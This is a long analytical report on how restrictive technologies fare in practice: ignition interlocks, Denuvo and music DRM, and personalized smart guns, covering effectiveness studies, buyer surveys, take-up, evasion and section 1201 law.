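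The 65 percent reduction comes mainly from studies of arrests among people who accepted a device. The randomized trials and the newer California estimates mostly showed smaller reductions. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, found no evidence in the review by Elder and colleagues that interlocks reduced alcohol-related crashes. The installation rate is also too high for this purpose if some offenders would have had an interlock by court order even without the new law.

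Higher installation rates could explain part of the gap in some states. In Washington State, which strengthened its law in several steps, 38 percent of first offenders arrested in late 2012 installed an interlock. IIHS estimates that 5.6 percent of these offenders were caught again, compared with 7.7 percent if the law had not changed, a 27 percent reduction. If interlocks cut reoffending by 65 percent among drivers who install them, a 38 percent installation rate would by itself produce a reduction of about 25 percent. IIHS calculates that reoffending could have fallen to 2 percent if every offender had installed one, but selection bias probably makes that projection too optimistic.

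Deterrence could matter more, since it can affect people the police never caught. After Nova Scotia introduced its interlock program, researchers found fewer alcohol-related charges, convictions and crashes in the whole population, not only among participants. But deterrence would have to remove another 22 percent of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes to raise a direct effect of 5 percent to 26 percent. That seems too much to expect from a penalty that follows few drunk trips.

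The results for different alcohol levels are a weak test of whether the laws themselves caused the reduction. A law aimed at repeat offenders and first offenders at 0.15 or more should have the largest effect on drivers at that level, whether it works through the device or through fear of it. Teoh and colleagues found the same 20 percent reduction at every level they examined, which would make sense if states passed such laws as part of a wider campaign against drunk driving. But the count of drivers over 0.08 includes everyone over 0.15, so a difference would have been hard to see.

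An effect of around 7 percent seems most believable, because McGinty and colleagues adjusted for other safety laws and because the devices plus some deterrence could produce it. The larger estimates probably include the effects of other state measures against drunk driving.

### Games that crackers reached early or late

Crackers defeat Denuvo in some games soon after release and in others only months later or never. The economist William Volckmann used these differences to estimate what the protection is worth. His study, described in heise's *Games*, covers 86 Denuvo games published on the PC game store Steam from September 2014 to the end of 2022.

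Volckmann estimates that a crack very soon after release costs a game about 20 percent of its total revenue. The loss shrinks with each week that Denuvo remains uncracked, and is close to zero if it lasts at least 12 weeks. This fits the earlier prediction about shared bypasses.

The estimate depends on crackers reaching games in a roughly random order. If they went for the most popular games first, early cracks would coincide with high sales and the study would understate the damage. According to TechSpot, Volckmann found that popularity, price, genre and style of play did not predict how soon a crack would appear.

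But the order was not random over time. Tom's Hardware describes a year and a half in which crackers nearly gave up, a recovery in 2017 that brought cracks on the day of release, and a long period with few cracks from 2020. Many of the early cracks must therefore come from the same few periods. If games released in 2017 lost sales faster after launch than games released in 2021, for reasons unrelated to piracy, that difference could look like an effect of cracking in the comparison.

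Volckmann also had to infer sales from the number of new customer reviews. In an online discussion, *But removing Denuvo DRM after 12 weeks*, an anonymous reader of the full paper lists several problems. Reviews from all countries count equally, though a sale in a poor country, where piracy is more common, usually brings in less money. Volckmann apparently acknowledges that new reviews overstate the fall in revenue. At most 18 of the games lost their protection within two weeks, so the figure for the earliest cracks is partly an extrapolation. An anonymous post is weak evidence about a paper's contents, but these problems are common for anyone who lacks the store's sales data. They make the 20 percent figure less certain than the finding that late cracks do little damage.

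Another objection is that some customers refuse to buy any game with Denuvo. All 86 games had it, so Volckmann could not count these lost sales. The study therefore estimates how much a publisher loses when Denuvo fails, but not how much it gains by using Denuvo.

Suppose an unprotected game loses 20 percent of its revenue to piracy, and a game whose protection holds for 12 weeks loses nothing. Ignoring the license fee, Denuvo would pay for itself if it always held that long and drove away fewer than 20 percent of buyers. If it held in only half of games and failed immediately in the rest, it would have to drive away fewer than about 11 percent.

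Nobody has measured how many buyers avoid a game because of DRM. Days before the James Bond game *007 First Light* was released in 2026, players learned that its publisher had added Denuvo. Techopedia reports that some said they had requested refunds, and others said they would wait to see whether the game was cracked early. People who post such statements are unlikely to be typical customers, and some may buy the game anyway.

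Publishers can avoid part of the problem by removing the protection some months after launch, as TechSpot notes Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have done. Volckmann expects them to lose almost nothing by it, and they may gain some sales from people who had been waiting for the removal.

### Music without copy protection

In April 2007 EMI, then one of the four major record companies, removed DRM from its entire catalogue. The other three did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap to estimate how DRM had affected sales. The sample contains 5,864 albums by 634 artists, drawn from a random selection of the companies' artists to include obscure records as well as hits.

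Zhang compared the change in digital sales of each EMI album after April 2007 with the change for the other three companies' albums over the same months. A general rise in downloads would increase sales at all four companies, so it would not be counted as an effect of EMI's decision. By this comparison, removing DRM increased digital sales by about 10 percent. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 8 to 13 percent.

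EMI's decision surprised the industry, and many people took the announcement for an April Fool's joke, so customers probably hadn't postponed purchases in expectation of it. EMI's digital sales were already higher than the other companies', but the gap showed no clear upward trend before the change. It grew in the first quarter afterward, before Amazon opened a store for unprotected music in October 2007, so Amazon can't explain the initial rise.

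Still, only one company made the change. Anything else that EMI did differently in 2007 could have affected thousands of its albums at once, and a large sample of albums doesn't solve that problem. Zhang therefore puts more weight on comparisons between different kinds of EMI albums. These found that the gains went to the less popular ones:

- Albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30 percent.
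- Albums that had sold fewer than 100,000 copies gained 24 percent.
- Albums that had sold more than a million copies showed no clear change. The margin of error runs from a 32 percent loss to a 23 percent gain.

Zhang's explanation is that sharing helps people discover music. Most listeners already know the hits from the radio, but they may buy an obscure album after a friend passes them a song. Another possibility is that buyers valued unprotected files more because they played on any device. To separate the two explanations, Zhang looked at artists who had also released albums with one of the other companies. Their obscure albums at those companies sold more after EMI's change, although the change had not made those albums easier to use. The increase was smaller than for the artists' EMI albums, so convenience may also have contributed.

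Sales of jazz and classical albums, which people seldom pirated, rose 28 percent. Sales of heavily pirated hip hop and R&B albums did not rise significantly, perhaps because fans were already sharing the music freely and had little left to discover.

The 10 percent average gives each album about the same weight, however many copies it sold, so it is not an estimate of the growth in EMI's total download revenue. Albums with more than a million sales accounted for 69 percent of all copies sold in the sample, and those with fewer than 50,000 for only 2 percent. Downloads were less concentrated on hits than CDs were, but a modest loss on the hits could still have canceled the gains on everything else. Zhang estimates that EMI earned over $8 million more, nearly all of it from lower-selling albums. Barney Wragg, the executive who made the decision, recalled a rise of about 10 percent in digital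 sales, but his figure has no comparison group.

The results for games and music differ because the protections had different effects on piracy. Anyone could already copy songs from a CD, so unprotected versions of most music were in circulation whether or not the downloads had DRM. Wragg told Zhang that no form of DRM had ever stopped flagrant piracy. The restriction mostly inconvenienced paying customers, and removing it did little harm. Denuvo can prevent piracy of a new game during the weeks when the game earns most of its money. An old game is more like EMI's back catalogue, because it has little revenue left to protect and removing the restriction can still attract customers who dislike it.

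### Which gun deaths could a smart gun prevent?

Too few people own smart guns for anyone to measure their effect on death rates. Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues (2003), in *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, instead examined individual deaths to judge whether a safety device would have prevented each one. They studied all 117 gun deaths that were accidental or of undetermined intent in Maryland and in Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998. They recorded details of the victim, shooter, weapon and circumstances, then used fixed rules to classify each death as preventable, possibly preventable or not preventable.

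They judged that a personalized gun would have prevented 43 of the deaths, or 37 percent. An indicator that shows when a gun is loaded would have prevented 23, and a device that stops a gun from firing without its magazine would have prevented 5. Some deaths were preventable by more than one device, so the total number of preventable deaths was 52. Deaths involving children were 3.3 times as likely as others to be preventable.

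Vernick and colleagues projected that the three devices together might have prevented 442 deaths in the United States in 2000 if every gun had had them. Based on the proportions in the sample, personalized guns alone would account for about 365 of these.

This method gives an upper limit for the deaths it covers, because it assumes that the device works perfectly and that people otherwise behave as before. It leaves out owners who disable the lock, parents who enroll a teenager as an authorized user, and families who become careless because they trust the gun. It also assumes that every existing gun is replaced or converted. The sample is small and comes from one state and one city, so the national share could well differ from 37 percent.

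A personalized gun would not prevent the many accidental deaths in which the authorized owner fires it. *Unintentional firearm deaths* (2010), which covers 363 deaths, found that someone other than the victim fired the shot in 78 percent of deaths among children under 15, but in only 19 percent among people aged 55 or older. A fingerprint reader would not protect an older man who shoots himself while cleaning his own pistol, but it could prevent some self-inflicted deaths, such as those of children who shoot themselves with a parent's pistol.

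The technology is better suited to the circumstances of children's unintentional gun deaths. *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* counted 1,262 such deaths from 2003 to 2021 in the federal reporting system, which did not cover every state for the whole period. In about two thirds of them, the shooter was playing with the gun or showing it to someone. Most happened in a house or apartment, often the victim's own.

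The personalized guns now on sale are all handguns, which also limits the deaths they could prevent. In federal data for 2022, *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* attributes 62.5 percent of accidental gun deaths to handguns and about 13 percent to rifles and shotguns. The type of gun was unknown in most of the rest.

Accidents are also a very small share of gun deaths. The advocacy group EFSGV, in *Unintentional Shootings*, counts 486 accidental deaths in 2019, about 1.2 percent of the total. If personalized guns prevented 37 percent of these, they would save about 180 lives a year, or fewer than one in 200 gun deaths. If only a tenth of guns had the technology and were as likely as others to be involved in accidents, the number would be about 18. It would be lower if the buyers were mostly families who already lock up their guns.

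Vernick and colleagues did not examine suicides or homicides, where the possible benefit is larger and harder to judge. *Firearm Deaths among Youth in the United States, 2007–2016* reports that 62 percent of young people's gun deaths were homicides, 32 percent were suicides and 5 percent were accidents. A personalized gun might stop a teenager in crisis from using a parent's pistol, unless the house also contains an ordinary gun. It might stop a murder with a stolen gun if the thief could not defeat the lock or get another weapon. It would not prevent suicides by authorized owners.

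The closest estimate that includes suicide is for locked storage. *Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* modeled a campaign to persuade parents to lock up all the guns in the house. It estimated that the campaign could prevent 6 to 32 percent of youth gun suicides and accidental gun deaths, depending on how likely it was to persuade parents. A smart gun locks itself, which spares parents the daily effort of storing it safely, but they would still have to buy one and lock up or get rid of any other guns.

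## Stated support and actual take-up

Estimates of how many deaths smart guns could prevent assume that people own them. For most of the past 20 years almost nobody could buy one, so researchers and the gun industry asked people whether they would buy one. The share who said yes ranges from 14 to 59 percent, depending largely on the question asked.

### Surveys about smart guns

In 2013 the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, hired a polling firm to survey American adults. According to NSSF (2019), 14 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to buy a smart gun. After hearing that such a gun would recognize its user by biometrics or radio and run on a battery, 74 percent of respondents and 84 percent of gun owners doubted that it would be reliable.

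Researchers at Johns Hopkins University got a very different answer in January 2015. They asked 3,949 people how willing they would be to choose a "childproof gun that fires only for authorized users" if they were buying a new handgun. According to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, 59 percent of all respondents and 43 percent of gun owners were willing. Security Magazine reports that willing gun owners outnumbered unwilling ones by more than two to one, so over a third of owners were neither willing nor unwilling.

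The Johns Hopkins question didn't mention a battery, electronics or price, so a gun owner might have imagined a simple mechanical lock. The university's press release, reproduced in Smart Tech Foundation's *John Hopkins Survey*, nevertheless said that people were willing to buy a "smart or childproof gun". Stephen Teret, one of the researchers, told The Trace that the result showed that a National Rifle Association campaign to make people worry about reliability had failed. The survey can't show that, because the question didn't mention anything that might fail.

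The two surveys may not contradict each other. The industry asked how likely people were to buy a smart gun, while Johns Hopkins asked what they would choose if they were already buying a handgun. If a quarter of adults expect to buy a handgun and 59 percent of those would pick a childproof one, about 15 percent of all adults would be likely buyers of one, almost exactly the industry's figure.

A second Johns Hopkins team, including the public health researcher Cassandra Crifasi, surveyed 1,444 gun owners online in 2016 and published the results in 2019. Although 79 percent of the owners thought dealers should stock smart guns alongside ordinary ones, only 18 percent said they were likely to buy one when told it would cost about $300 more, and 5 percent said they were very likely to. The Trace reports that 70 percent worried about reliability and more than half about cost.

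| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun industry, 2013 | American adults | How likely they were to buy a smart gun | 14% likely |
| Johns Hopkins, 2015 | Adults, about half of them gun owners | Whether they would choose a "childproof" gun if buying a handgun | 59% willing; 43% of gun owners |
| Johns Hopkins, 2016 | Gun owners | Whether dealers should stock smart guns as well as ordinary ones | 79% in favor |
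| Johns Hopkins, 2016 | The same gun owners | Whether they would buy one at about $300 extra | 18% likely |

Gun owners' interest was 25 percentage points lower in the second Johns Hopkins survey than in the first. The price probably explains much of the difference, but the change in wording from "childproof" to "personalized" may too. The 79 percent figure measures how many owners think shops should offer the guns, which they can believe without wanting one.

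NSSF argues that even the 5 percent is too high, because people who answer online surveys know more about technology than average and the real price would be well above the one in the question. The complaint about the sample is not very convincing, because only 48 percent of these gun owners had even heard of smart guns, according to KUNC's *Very Few Gun Owners Want To Buy A Smart Gun*. The complaint about price is correct, and the researchers had made it themselves. Biofire's pistol costs $1,499, more than twice as much as a regular gun, so the real premium is at least $750. NSSF also accuses the researchers of a gun-control agenda, but it has its own interest in the result, since evidence of weak demand helps its members argue against mandates.

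People may overstate their interest in guns of any kind. In a Morning Consult poll reported by Gizmodo, 43 percent of adults were interested in smart guns and 48 percent in ordinary ones, but only about 30 percent of American adults own a gun. The gap between interest in ordinary guns and ownership suggests that interest in smart guns is a poor forecast of sales.

### The market in 2026

Until recently there were almost no sales to compare with the surveys. The Armatix iP1 reached the American market in 2014 at nearly $1,800, at least triple the price of many pistols, and fired a .22 cartridge that some owners consider too weak for self-defense. A dealer in Nebraska told Fortune (2015) that he had sold some, though he wouldn't say how many, so the Maryland Handgun Roster Board is probably wrong to believe that Armatix never sold any in the United States.

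The Maryland board's July 2026 report describes the past year as a turning point, with three personalized handguns now on sale, one of them approved in Maryland:

| Handgun | Price | Where buyers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Lodestar LNK9 | $994.99 | The company's website; Maryland approval pending when the board wrote |
| Biofire Smart Gun | From $1,499 | The company's website; approved in Maryland |
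| Free State Firearms Sentry | $1,895 to $3,495 | A few partner dealers; not submitted to Maryland |

The three companies are all small, and none has disclosed its sales. Colt, Remington and FN once said they were working on personalized handguns, but the board sees no sign that they have continued, and no major manufacturer has announced plans to make one. The only police user the board mentions is the sheriff's office of Real County, Texas, which uses the Sentry when transporting prisoners.

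Biofire began taking orders for its smart gun in April 2023 with a refundable $149 deposit, according to SHOT Business, and shipped the first guns to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Kloepfer (2025), in *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, told a Massachusetts commission that the company had received "thousands" of deposits from all fifty states. A deposit is stronger evidence of demand than a survey answer, but it is only a tenth of the price and the customer can still back out.

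Even 10,000 deposits would be few in this market. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* cites an industry count of 8.1 million handguns supplied to American buyers in 2023. At that rate, 10,000 deposits over two years would equal about 0.06 percent of the handguns supplied. That is far below the 18 percent in the survey, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey figure has no time frame for when those owners would buy.

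Some of that gap is due to supply. Biofire spent 2024 on testing and limited production, and didn't plan full production until 2025. It also sells a single model, a large pistol for home defense, while a buyer might want a gun to carry or hunt with. The Maryland board thinks each of the three guns suits only a narrow set of uses. So low ownership doesn't prove that hardly anyone wants a smart gun.

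Biometric Update also mentions, with a warning, a market research estimate that Americans spent $87.8 million on smart guns in 2024. At Biofire's price, that would buy more than 58,000 guns. The company had barely started shipping that year, so the estimate is very unlikely to reflect actual sales of personalized guns.

### Why buyers worry about reliability

Adding a lock can't make a gun more likely to fire for its owner. If a pistol fires 99.9 percent of the time and its lock opens 99.9 percent of the time, the two together work about 99.8 percent of the time, assuming they fail independently. But many owners keep a gun specifically for emergencies, when their hands may be wet or dirty and the gun may have sat untouched for months, so failure rates that engineers measure in calm conditions may not apply.

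Batteries add to the worry. Lodestar recommends charging the LNK9 every day, although a "deep sleep" mode extends battery life to five days. Biofire says one charge can last up to a month and that its gun warns the owner before the battery runs out.

Buyers also can't check a manufacturer's claims. To be 95 percent confident that a lock fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a buyer would have to try it about 3,000 times without a failure. Without independent tests, buyers have mostly had a few conspicuous failures to judge by. A Biofire prototype twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. Kloepfer blamed unfinished mechanical parts and said that the electronics had been fully tested. Williams, writing for a gun-rights group, quotes him as saying that some pre-production guns fired hundreds of rounds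 without a malfunction while others malfunctioned once per magazine. These were prototypes, so their performance is weak evidence of the finished gun's reliability.

According to Fortune, many smart-gun advocates expect private buyers to trust the guns only after police or soldiers adopt them. Police don't want to go first either. The head of one large police union said officers shouldn't be "guinea pigs", and a sheriff in Washington State said he would be interested if the guns worked "110 percent of the time".

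The owner of a smart gun would have to accept the risk that the lock fails in an emergency to reduce the risk that a child or thief fires the gun. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner has a 1 in 100 chance of ever needing to fire in an emergency, and that the lock fails in 1 in 100 emergencies. The chance that the lock leaves the owner defenseless is then 1 in 10,000. In a house with curious children, the chance of an unauthorized shot could easily be higher, in which case the smart gun would be the safer choice. But owners probably feel that they can control the risk to children by hiding the gun or locking it up, while they can do nothing about a sensor that fails.

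Locked storage also gives gun owners a cheaper way to get much of the same protection. *Firearm locking device preferences among firearm owners in the USA* (Buck-Atkinson, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies and found that owners seemed to prefer larger devices such as lockboxes and safes, although few of the studies asked about preferences directly. A safe also takes time to open and may have electronics that fail, but it leaves the gun unchanged and works for guns the family already has.

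Only about 36 percent of gun owners keep all their guns locked. The owners who need smart guns least are the most interested in them. In the 2016 survey, owners who already stored their guns safely were 50 percent more likely than others to say they would buy one.

Smart guns may also attract people who don't own a gun. Biofire designed its pistol for home defense partly because that is why many Americans buy their first gun. The Johns Hopkins researchers and some gun-control advocates worry about these sales. A smart gun is probably safer than the ordinary pistol it replaces, but it is more dangerous than no gun. Nobody has published figures on how many buyers fall into each group.

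### Drivers who turn down an interlock

Ignition interlocks work well enough for courts to order them, but drivers would rather not have them. In the programs that Elder and colleagues reviewed, participation ranged from under 1 percent to 64 percent, with a median of 13 percent. The range is wide partly because some studies counted participants as a share of everyone eligible and others as a share of those who had received an offer.

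Voas estimates that about 20 percent of offenders installed an interlock in 2013, which is roughly consistent with national counts. The number of interlocks in use rose from about 200,000 in 2009 to more than 300,000 by 2014. If each stays in a car for about a year, 300,000 interlocks cover about a fifth of the 1.4 million people arrested for drunk driving each year.

Early supporters expected offenders to welcome ignition interlocks, which let them drive legally instead of losing their licenses. But only 10 to 20 percent choose an interlock over a short suspension, mainly, it seems, because a suspension is easy to ignore. Up to 80 percent of suspended drivers keep driving, and police need a reason to stop a car before they can check the driver's license. If a driver expects a 1 in 20 chance of being caught during the suspension and a $2,000 penalty, ignoring the suspension has an expected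 cost of $100, and the driver can still drink before driving. An interlock involves fees, regular service visits and a record of every failed test.

Long suspensions can make this worse. By the time drivers become eligible for an interlock, they may have driven illegally for months and found the risk tolerable. Many offenders wait a year or more after they could get their licenses back, and up to a third never get them back. In some states a driver can wait until the interlock requirement expires. Florida closed that gap by requiring drivers to use the device for a period no matter how long they wait, but this has no effect on people who never apply.

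Laws that required interlocks often achieved little, sometimes because they conflicted with other laws. Several states required judges to order interlocks for repeat offenders but also barred those offenders from driving, so few judges ordered them. In early programs, courts often did not report their orders to the motor vehicle agency, so an officer who stopped a driver could not tell that the car should have an interlock.

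New Mexico did more than most states to get interlocks installed. It let suspended drivers get a special license as soon as they installed one, required the device for serious and repeat offenders from 2003, and extended the requirement to all convicted offenders from 2006. It also subsidized interlocks for people with low incomes. Yet by 2006 only 25 percent of arrested drivers had an interlock.

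That figure makes the law look weaker than it was. About a third of people arrested for drunk driving in New Mexico are not convicted, so a law that applies only after conviction doesn't cover them. If all the interlocks had gone to convicted drivers, about 37 percent of those drivers would have had one. The broadest requirement was also new in 2006. Even so, many convicted drivers avoided it by saying they had no car or promising not to drive, and they could then drive a car registered to somebody else.

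Take-up was much higher when the alternative was worse than a suspension. Elder and colleagues cite a study in which offenders had to choose between an interlock and home arrest with electronic monitoring, and about two thirds chose the interlock. Home arrest is harder to evade than a suspension, which gives offenders more reason to choose the interlock. The authorities can tell when someone leaves the house, but they can't easily tell when a suspended driver gets into a car.

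Strict enforcement seems to help even with drivers who never get an interlock. In one county, an aggressive judge got interlocks into the cars of 62 percent of eligible offenders. Compared with the surrounding counties, re-arrests fell by 40 percent among first-time offenders and 22 percent among repeat offenders, including those who never installed one. Since a single judge ran the program, something else about that court could explain part of the difference.

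Elder and colleagues warn that higher take-up may make an interlock program less effective if the program doesn't add staff to supervise the additional drivers.

### Sellers who drop copy protection

Customers rarely choose DRM, because it comes with the game or film they buy. Take-up among paying customers can therefore be close to 100 percent even if none of them want it. The seller decides whether to include it, can see the sales figures, and loses money if the decision is wrong.

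EMI's three big competitors had warned about piracy for years and had good reason to keep DRM if it protected their sales. Yet they followed EMI in dropping it from downloads, after two years in which they could see how EMI fared. Their decision suggests that they no longer thought DRM on downloads was worth keeping, which fits Zhang's estimate of a modest sales gain from removing it. They may also have wanted more bargaining power with Apple, whose copy protection tied customers to its players and store.

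But the record companies didn't give up DRM altogether. Subscription services still use it, because a subscriber pays for temporary access and an unprotected file would keep working after the subscription ended. Someone who buys a song is supposed to keep it, so DRM on purchased songs mostly interfered with what the customer had paid for.

Game publishers are divided over DRM. GOG, an online shop that opened in 2008, has a policy of selling games without it. The shop started with old games, but its founder, the Polish company CD Projekt, later released its own new games there without DRM too. These included *The Witcher 3* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, which each sold tens of millions of copies. Their sales show that a big new game can succeed without DRM, but not how much it would have earned with it. CD Projekt also had an interest in promoting GOG. Other large publishers still pay for Denuvo,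 a DRM system, when they launch games.

These decisions show what sellers expect to be profitable, but they are biased evidence of what would happen if DRM were dropped elsewhere, because the publishers most willing to sell through GOG are presumably those that expect to lose least from piracy.

### Mandates, worse alternatives and defaults

A default works for games because each game has only one publisher. A player who dislikes Denuvo can't buy the same new game from a competitor without it, and most would rather have the protected game than none. But music buyers could get the same songs without protection on CD. Handguns differ even more from games because American buyers can choose among thousands of ordinary models. If one manufacturer fitted a lock to all its pistols, customers who disliked it could buy from another. A voluntary default would probably last only if most of the large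 manufacturers adopted it together, and none of them currently sells a smart gun.

A mandate could take away that choice, but it needs a product that can replace what it bans. Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that no company could supply a whole state's demand for handguns, so a mandate would amount to a ban. His opposition is somewhat more credible because a mandate would probably benefit Biofire by removing most of its competition. But opposing one also helps him with customers who fear that smart guns will become compulsory, as New Jersey's 2002 law threatened.

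Interlock laws avoid the supply problem because manufacturers can provide enough devices, but they do little if drivers can opt out by accepting a suspension that nobody enforces. To get people to accept a restriction they don't want, a legislature has to make refusal unpleasant and be able to detect it. The threat of home arrest did both for interlocks. A similar threat is hard to imagine for smart guns, whose buyers have committed no offense and in most cases already own an ordinary gun.

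The remaining option is to subsidize smart guns. Massachusetts's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025) recommended exempting them from sales tax for five years. The commission voted 10 to 2 for this, with the gun industry's representative in favor. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, the exemption would save the buyer of a $1,499 pistol about $94, but the pistol costs at least $750 more than an ordinary gun. Kloepfer told the commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to make, so the price may not fall soon.

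A tax break also does nothing about reliability, which worried more gun owners than cost did. Kloepfer proposed that states have their police firearms experts evaluate smart guns independently. If the guns passed, publishing the results might persuade more buyers than saving $94 would.

The commission also voted 7 to 5 for an exemption limited to buyers who trade in an ordinary gun. Fewer people would probably use it, and the industry's representative voted against it. But each sale under it would remove an ordinary gun from the house, whereas the broader exemption would also subsidize people who buy a smart gun and keep an ordinary one.

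## Records of bypass, substitution and illegal trade

Records such as arrest files, court papers, interlock logs and website download counts show what people do with restricted tools once they have them. These records were usually kept for another purpose. Unlike surveys or expert tests, they describe real behavior, but only the part that someone noticed.

### Drivers who use another car

The clearest figures on interlock evasion come from New Mexico. Voas reports that in a sample of drivers with interlocks there, police re-arrested 1.9 percent for drunk driving in a vehicle without one. That group made up 76 percent of all re-arrested drivers, so police re-arrested about 2.5 percent of the sample overall, and about 0.6 percent in a car with an interlock.

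So most of the evasion that ended in an arrest was substitution. An interlock that nobody could defeat would have prevented at most a quarter of the re-arrests, and fewer if some of the drivers it stopped had borrowed another car instead.

The estimate from the first Maryland trial is one arrest for every 200 drunk trips. At that rate, 19 arrests per 1,000 drivers would mean 3,800 drunk trips in other cars, assuming police catch these drivers as often as other drunk drivers.

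However, Elder and colleagues cite evidence that having a second vehicle available did not greatly reduce an interlock's effect. The two findings are compatible. If the interlock blocks most drunk trips in the driver's own car, the few remaining offenses will mostly happen in other cars, even if drivers seldom use those cars.

Interlock logs also suggest, though less firmly, that drivers do not regularly switch to another car. Failed startup tests become rarer over time, but the number of engine starts hardly changes, whereas a driver who regularly used another car would start this one less often. Voas also reports that in a Canadian study of 300 offenders, blood, hair and urine samples showed no fall in total drinking while the interlock was installed. Many drivers apparently continued to drink and to drive but learned to keep the two separate. However, each log covers only one car, and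 a few drunk trips a month in a spouse's car would barely change the number of starts it records.

Voas considers tampering a lesser problem than substitution. Some drivers interfere with the power supply or use breath that isn't their own, but the device detects or defeats most of these attempts. According to Elder and colleagues, interlocks became very difficult to bypass undetected after manufacturers redesigned them in the 1990s, provided they were serviced every 30 days. Logs can't confirm this because they contain only the attempts that the device detected. Arrests provide a partial check, since the 0.6 percent whom police caught drunk in an interlocked car had either bypassed the device or started drinking after they set off.

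Immediate reports matter because a driver with an older device could drive drunk for weeks before anyone read the log. Manufacturers have also worked on interlocks that shut down after an attempted bypass unless the driver brings the car in within about 48 hours.

Cameras address a different weakness, which is that a sober relative can take the test for the driver. They also let a court require breath tests on days when the car stays parked, so a driver who may be using another car at least has to be sober when tested. In 2014 Voas called cameras and faster reporting promising but gave no measurement of how much drunk driving they prevent. Checking the odometer was still the usual way to detect drivers who used another car. Service companies reported cars with suspiciously low mileage, but Voas could not tell whether the authorities acted on these reports.

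Interlock logs can help identify drivers who are more likely to reoffend. Florida kept some first-time offenders on the interlock for up to a year instead of six months because they had three or more violations. After the devices were removed, these drivers reoffended at a rate of about 4 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for those who had finished on time.

### Stolen smart guns

Hardly any smart gun bypasses are on record outside demonstrations such as Plore's, but that is very weak evidence that the locks are strong. Thieves steal roughly 300,000 of the about 400 million guns in the US each year. At that rate, if 10,000 smart guns were in use, thieves would steal seven or eight a year.

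Suppose police recovered eight stolen smart guns and found every lock intact. If thieves could defeat 30 percent of such locks, a sample of eight would still contain no defeated locks about 6 percent of the time. There is no sign that anybody collects even this much information.

Thieves also have little reason to bypass a smart gun's lock. Someone who steals a locked gun can throw it away and find an ordinary one, and a dealer in stolen guns gains little by learning to unlock a model that almost never turns up. Both would have more reason to try if smart guns became common.

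### Chips for game consoles

A modification chip, or modchip, is a small circuit that lets a game console run copied games or other unapproved software. Anyone can share the game files, but each console needs its own chip, which many owners pay someone to install. In 2007, US customs agents searched 32 homes and businesses in 16 states for modchips and similar devices.

The best-known prosecution involved Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for hacking Nintendo and other consoles. In 2022 a federal court in Seattle sentenced one member, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one. Prosecutors put the industry's losses at more than $65 million, but that figure depends on how many users would otherwise have bought the games. When Bowser was sentenced, neither of the other two men charged had appeared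 in an American court.

Small installers have been harder to convict. In 2010 prosecutors dropped their case against a California student accused of modifying consoles for money, midway through the trial. The trade continued after Bowser was sentenced, and in 2025 a Michigan seller of modified Nintendo consoles agreed to pay Nintendo $2 million. Court cases like these cover only what prosecutors and companies chose to pursue, and nobody has a reliable count of the chips sold.

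### What section 1201 forbids

The main American law against this trade is section 1201 of the copyright code, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the lock on a game, and making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. It also bans tools for defeating measures that restrict copying, but not the act itself, because some copying is legal.

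Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, exempts certain uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. In 2021 the Librarian allowed console owners to bypass a lock to repair a disc drive, and in 2024 allowed bypassing locks to repair restaurants' food equipment, including ice cream machines. These exemptions lapse after three years unless the Librarian renews them. They also don't give anyone the right to sell a bypass device, even to an owner who is allowed to bypass the lock.

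In 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected an exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office thought the obstacles they described came mainly from providers' terms of use and account bans, which section 1201 doesn't govern.

A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device, or the victim's actual losses. Offenders can go to prison only if they acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain, and the maximum for a first offense is five years. A modchip seller therefore risks much more than a hobbyist who gives a crack away.

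Nobody can count the people whom section 1201 has discouraged from writing or selling a bypass. A 2026 lawsuit offers some recent evidence of this deterrent effect because it threatened a very small group whose output is public.

### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

The first full crack of a 2025 game protected by Denuvo came in 2026, Flores (2026) reports in *A Denuvo Game From 2025 Has Been Cracked By Pirates*. The game, *Doom: The Dark Ages*, had come out in May 2025, so the protection lasted at least seven months, well beyond the 12 weeks after which a crack costs the publisher little.

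In spring 2026, a new kind of bypass spread that leaves Denuvo in place but runs beneath Windows and gives the protection false answers. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* reported that pirated copies of some major games were appearing within hours of launch. In April, HotHardware cited reports that every single-player Denuvo game, except virtual reality titles, could be cracked or bypassed. Irdeto promised a fix.

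To use these shared bypasses, the player has to switch off some of Windows' security features, which TechSpot calls a potentially significant compromise. An anonymous cracker known as voices38 makes the older kind of crack, which alters Denuvo's checks directly and doesn't change Windows. *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates* (Flores, 2026) reports that a crack of this kind took 41 days for *Resident Evil Requiem*, the first 2026 release to be fully cracked. A bypass of the newer kind already existed, so the game's protection lasted about six weeks for players unwilling to weaken their computer's security and less for everyone else.

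Very few people crack Denuvo, a DRM system for games. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that one group, DenuvOwO, had bypassed it in more than 60 games by September 2026, and that another group, RUNE, can now bypass it too. Voices38 released five cracks in one day that month.

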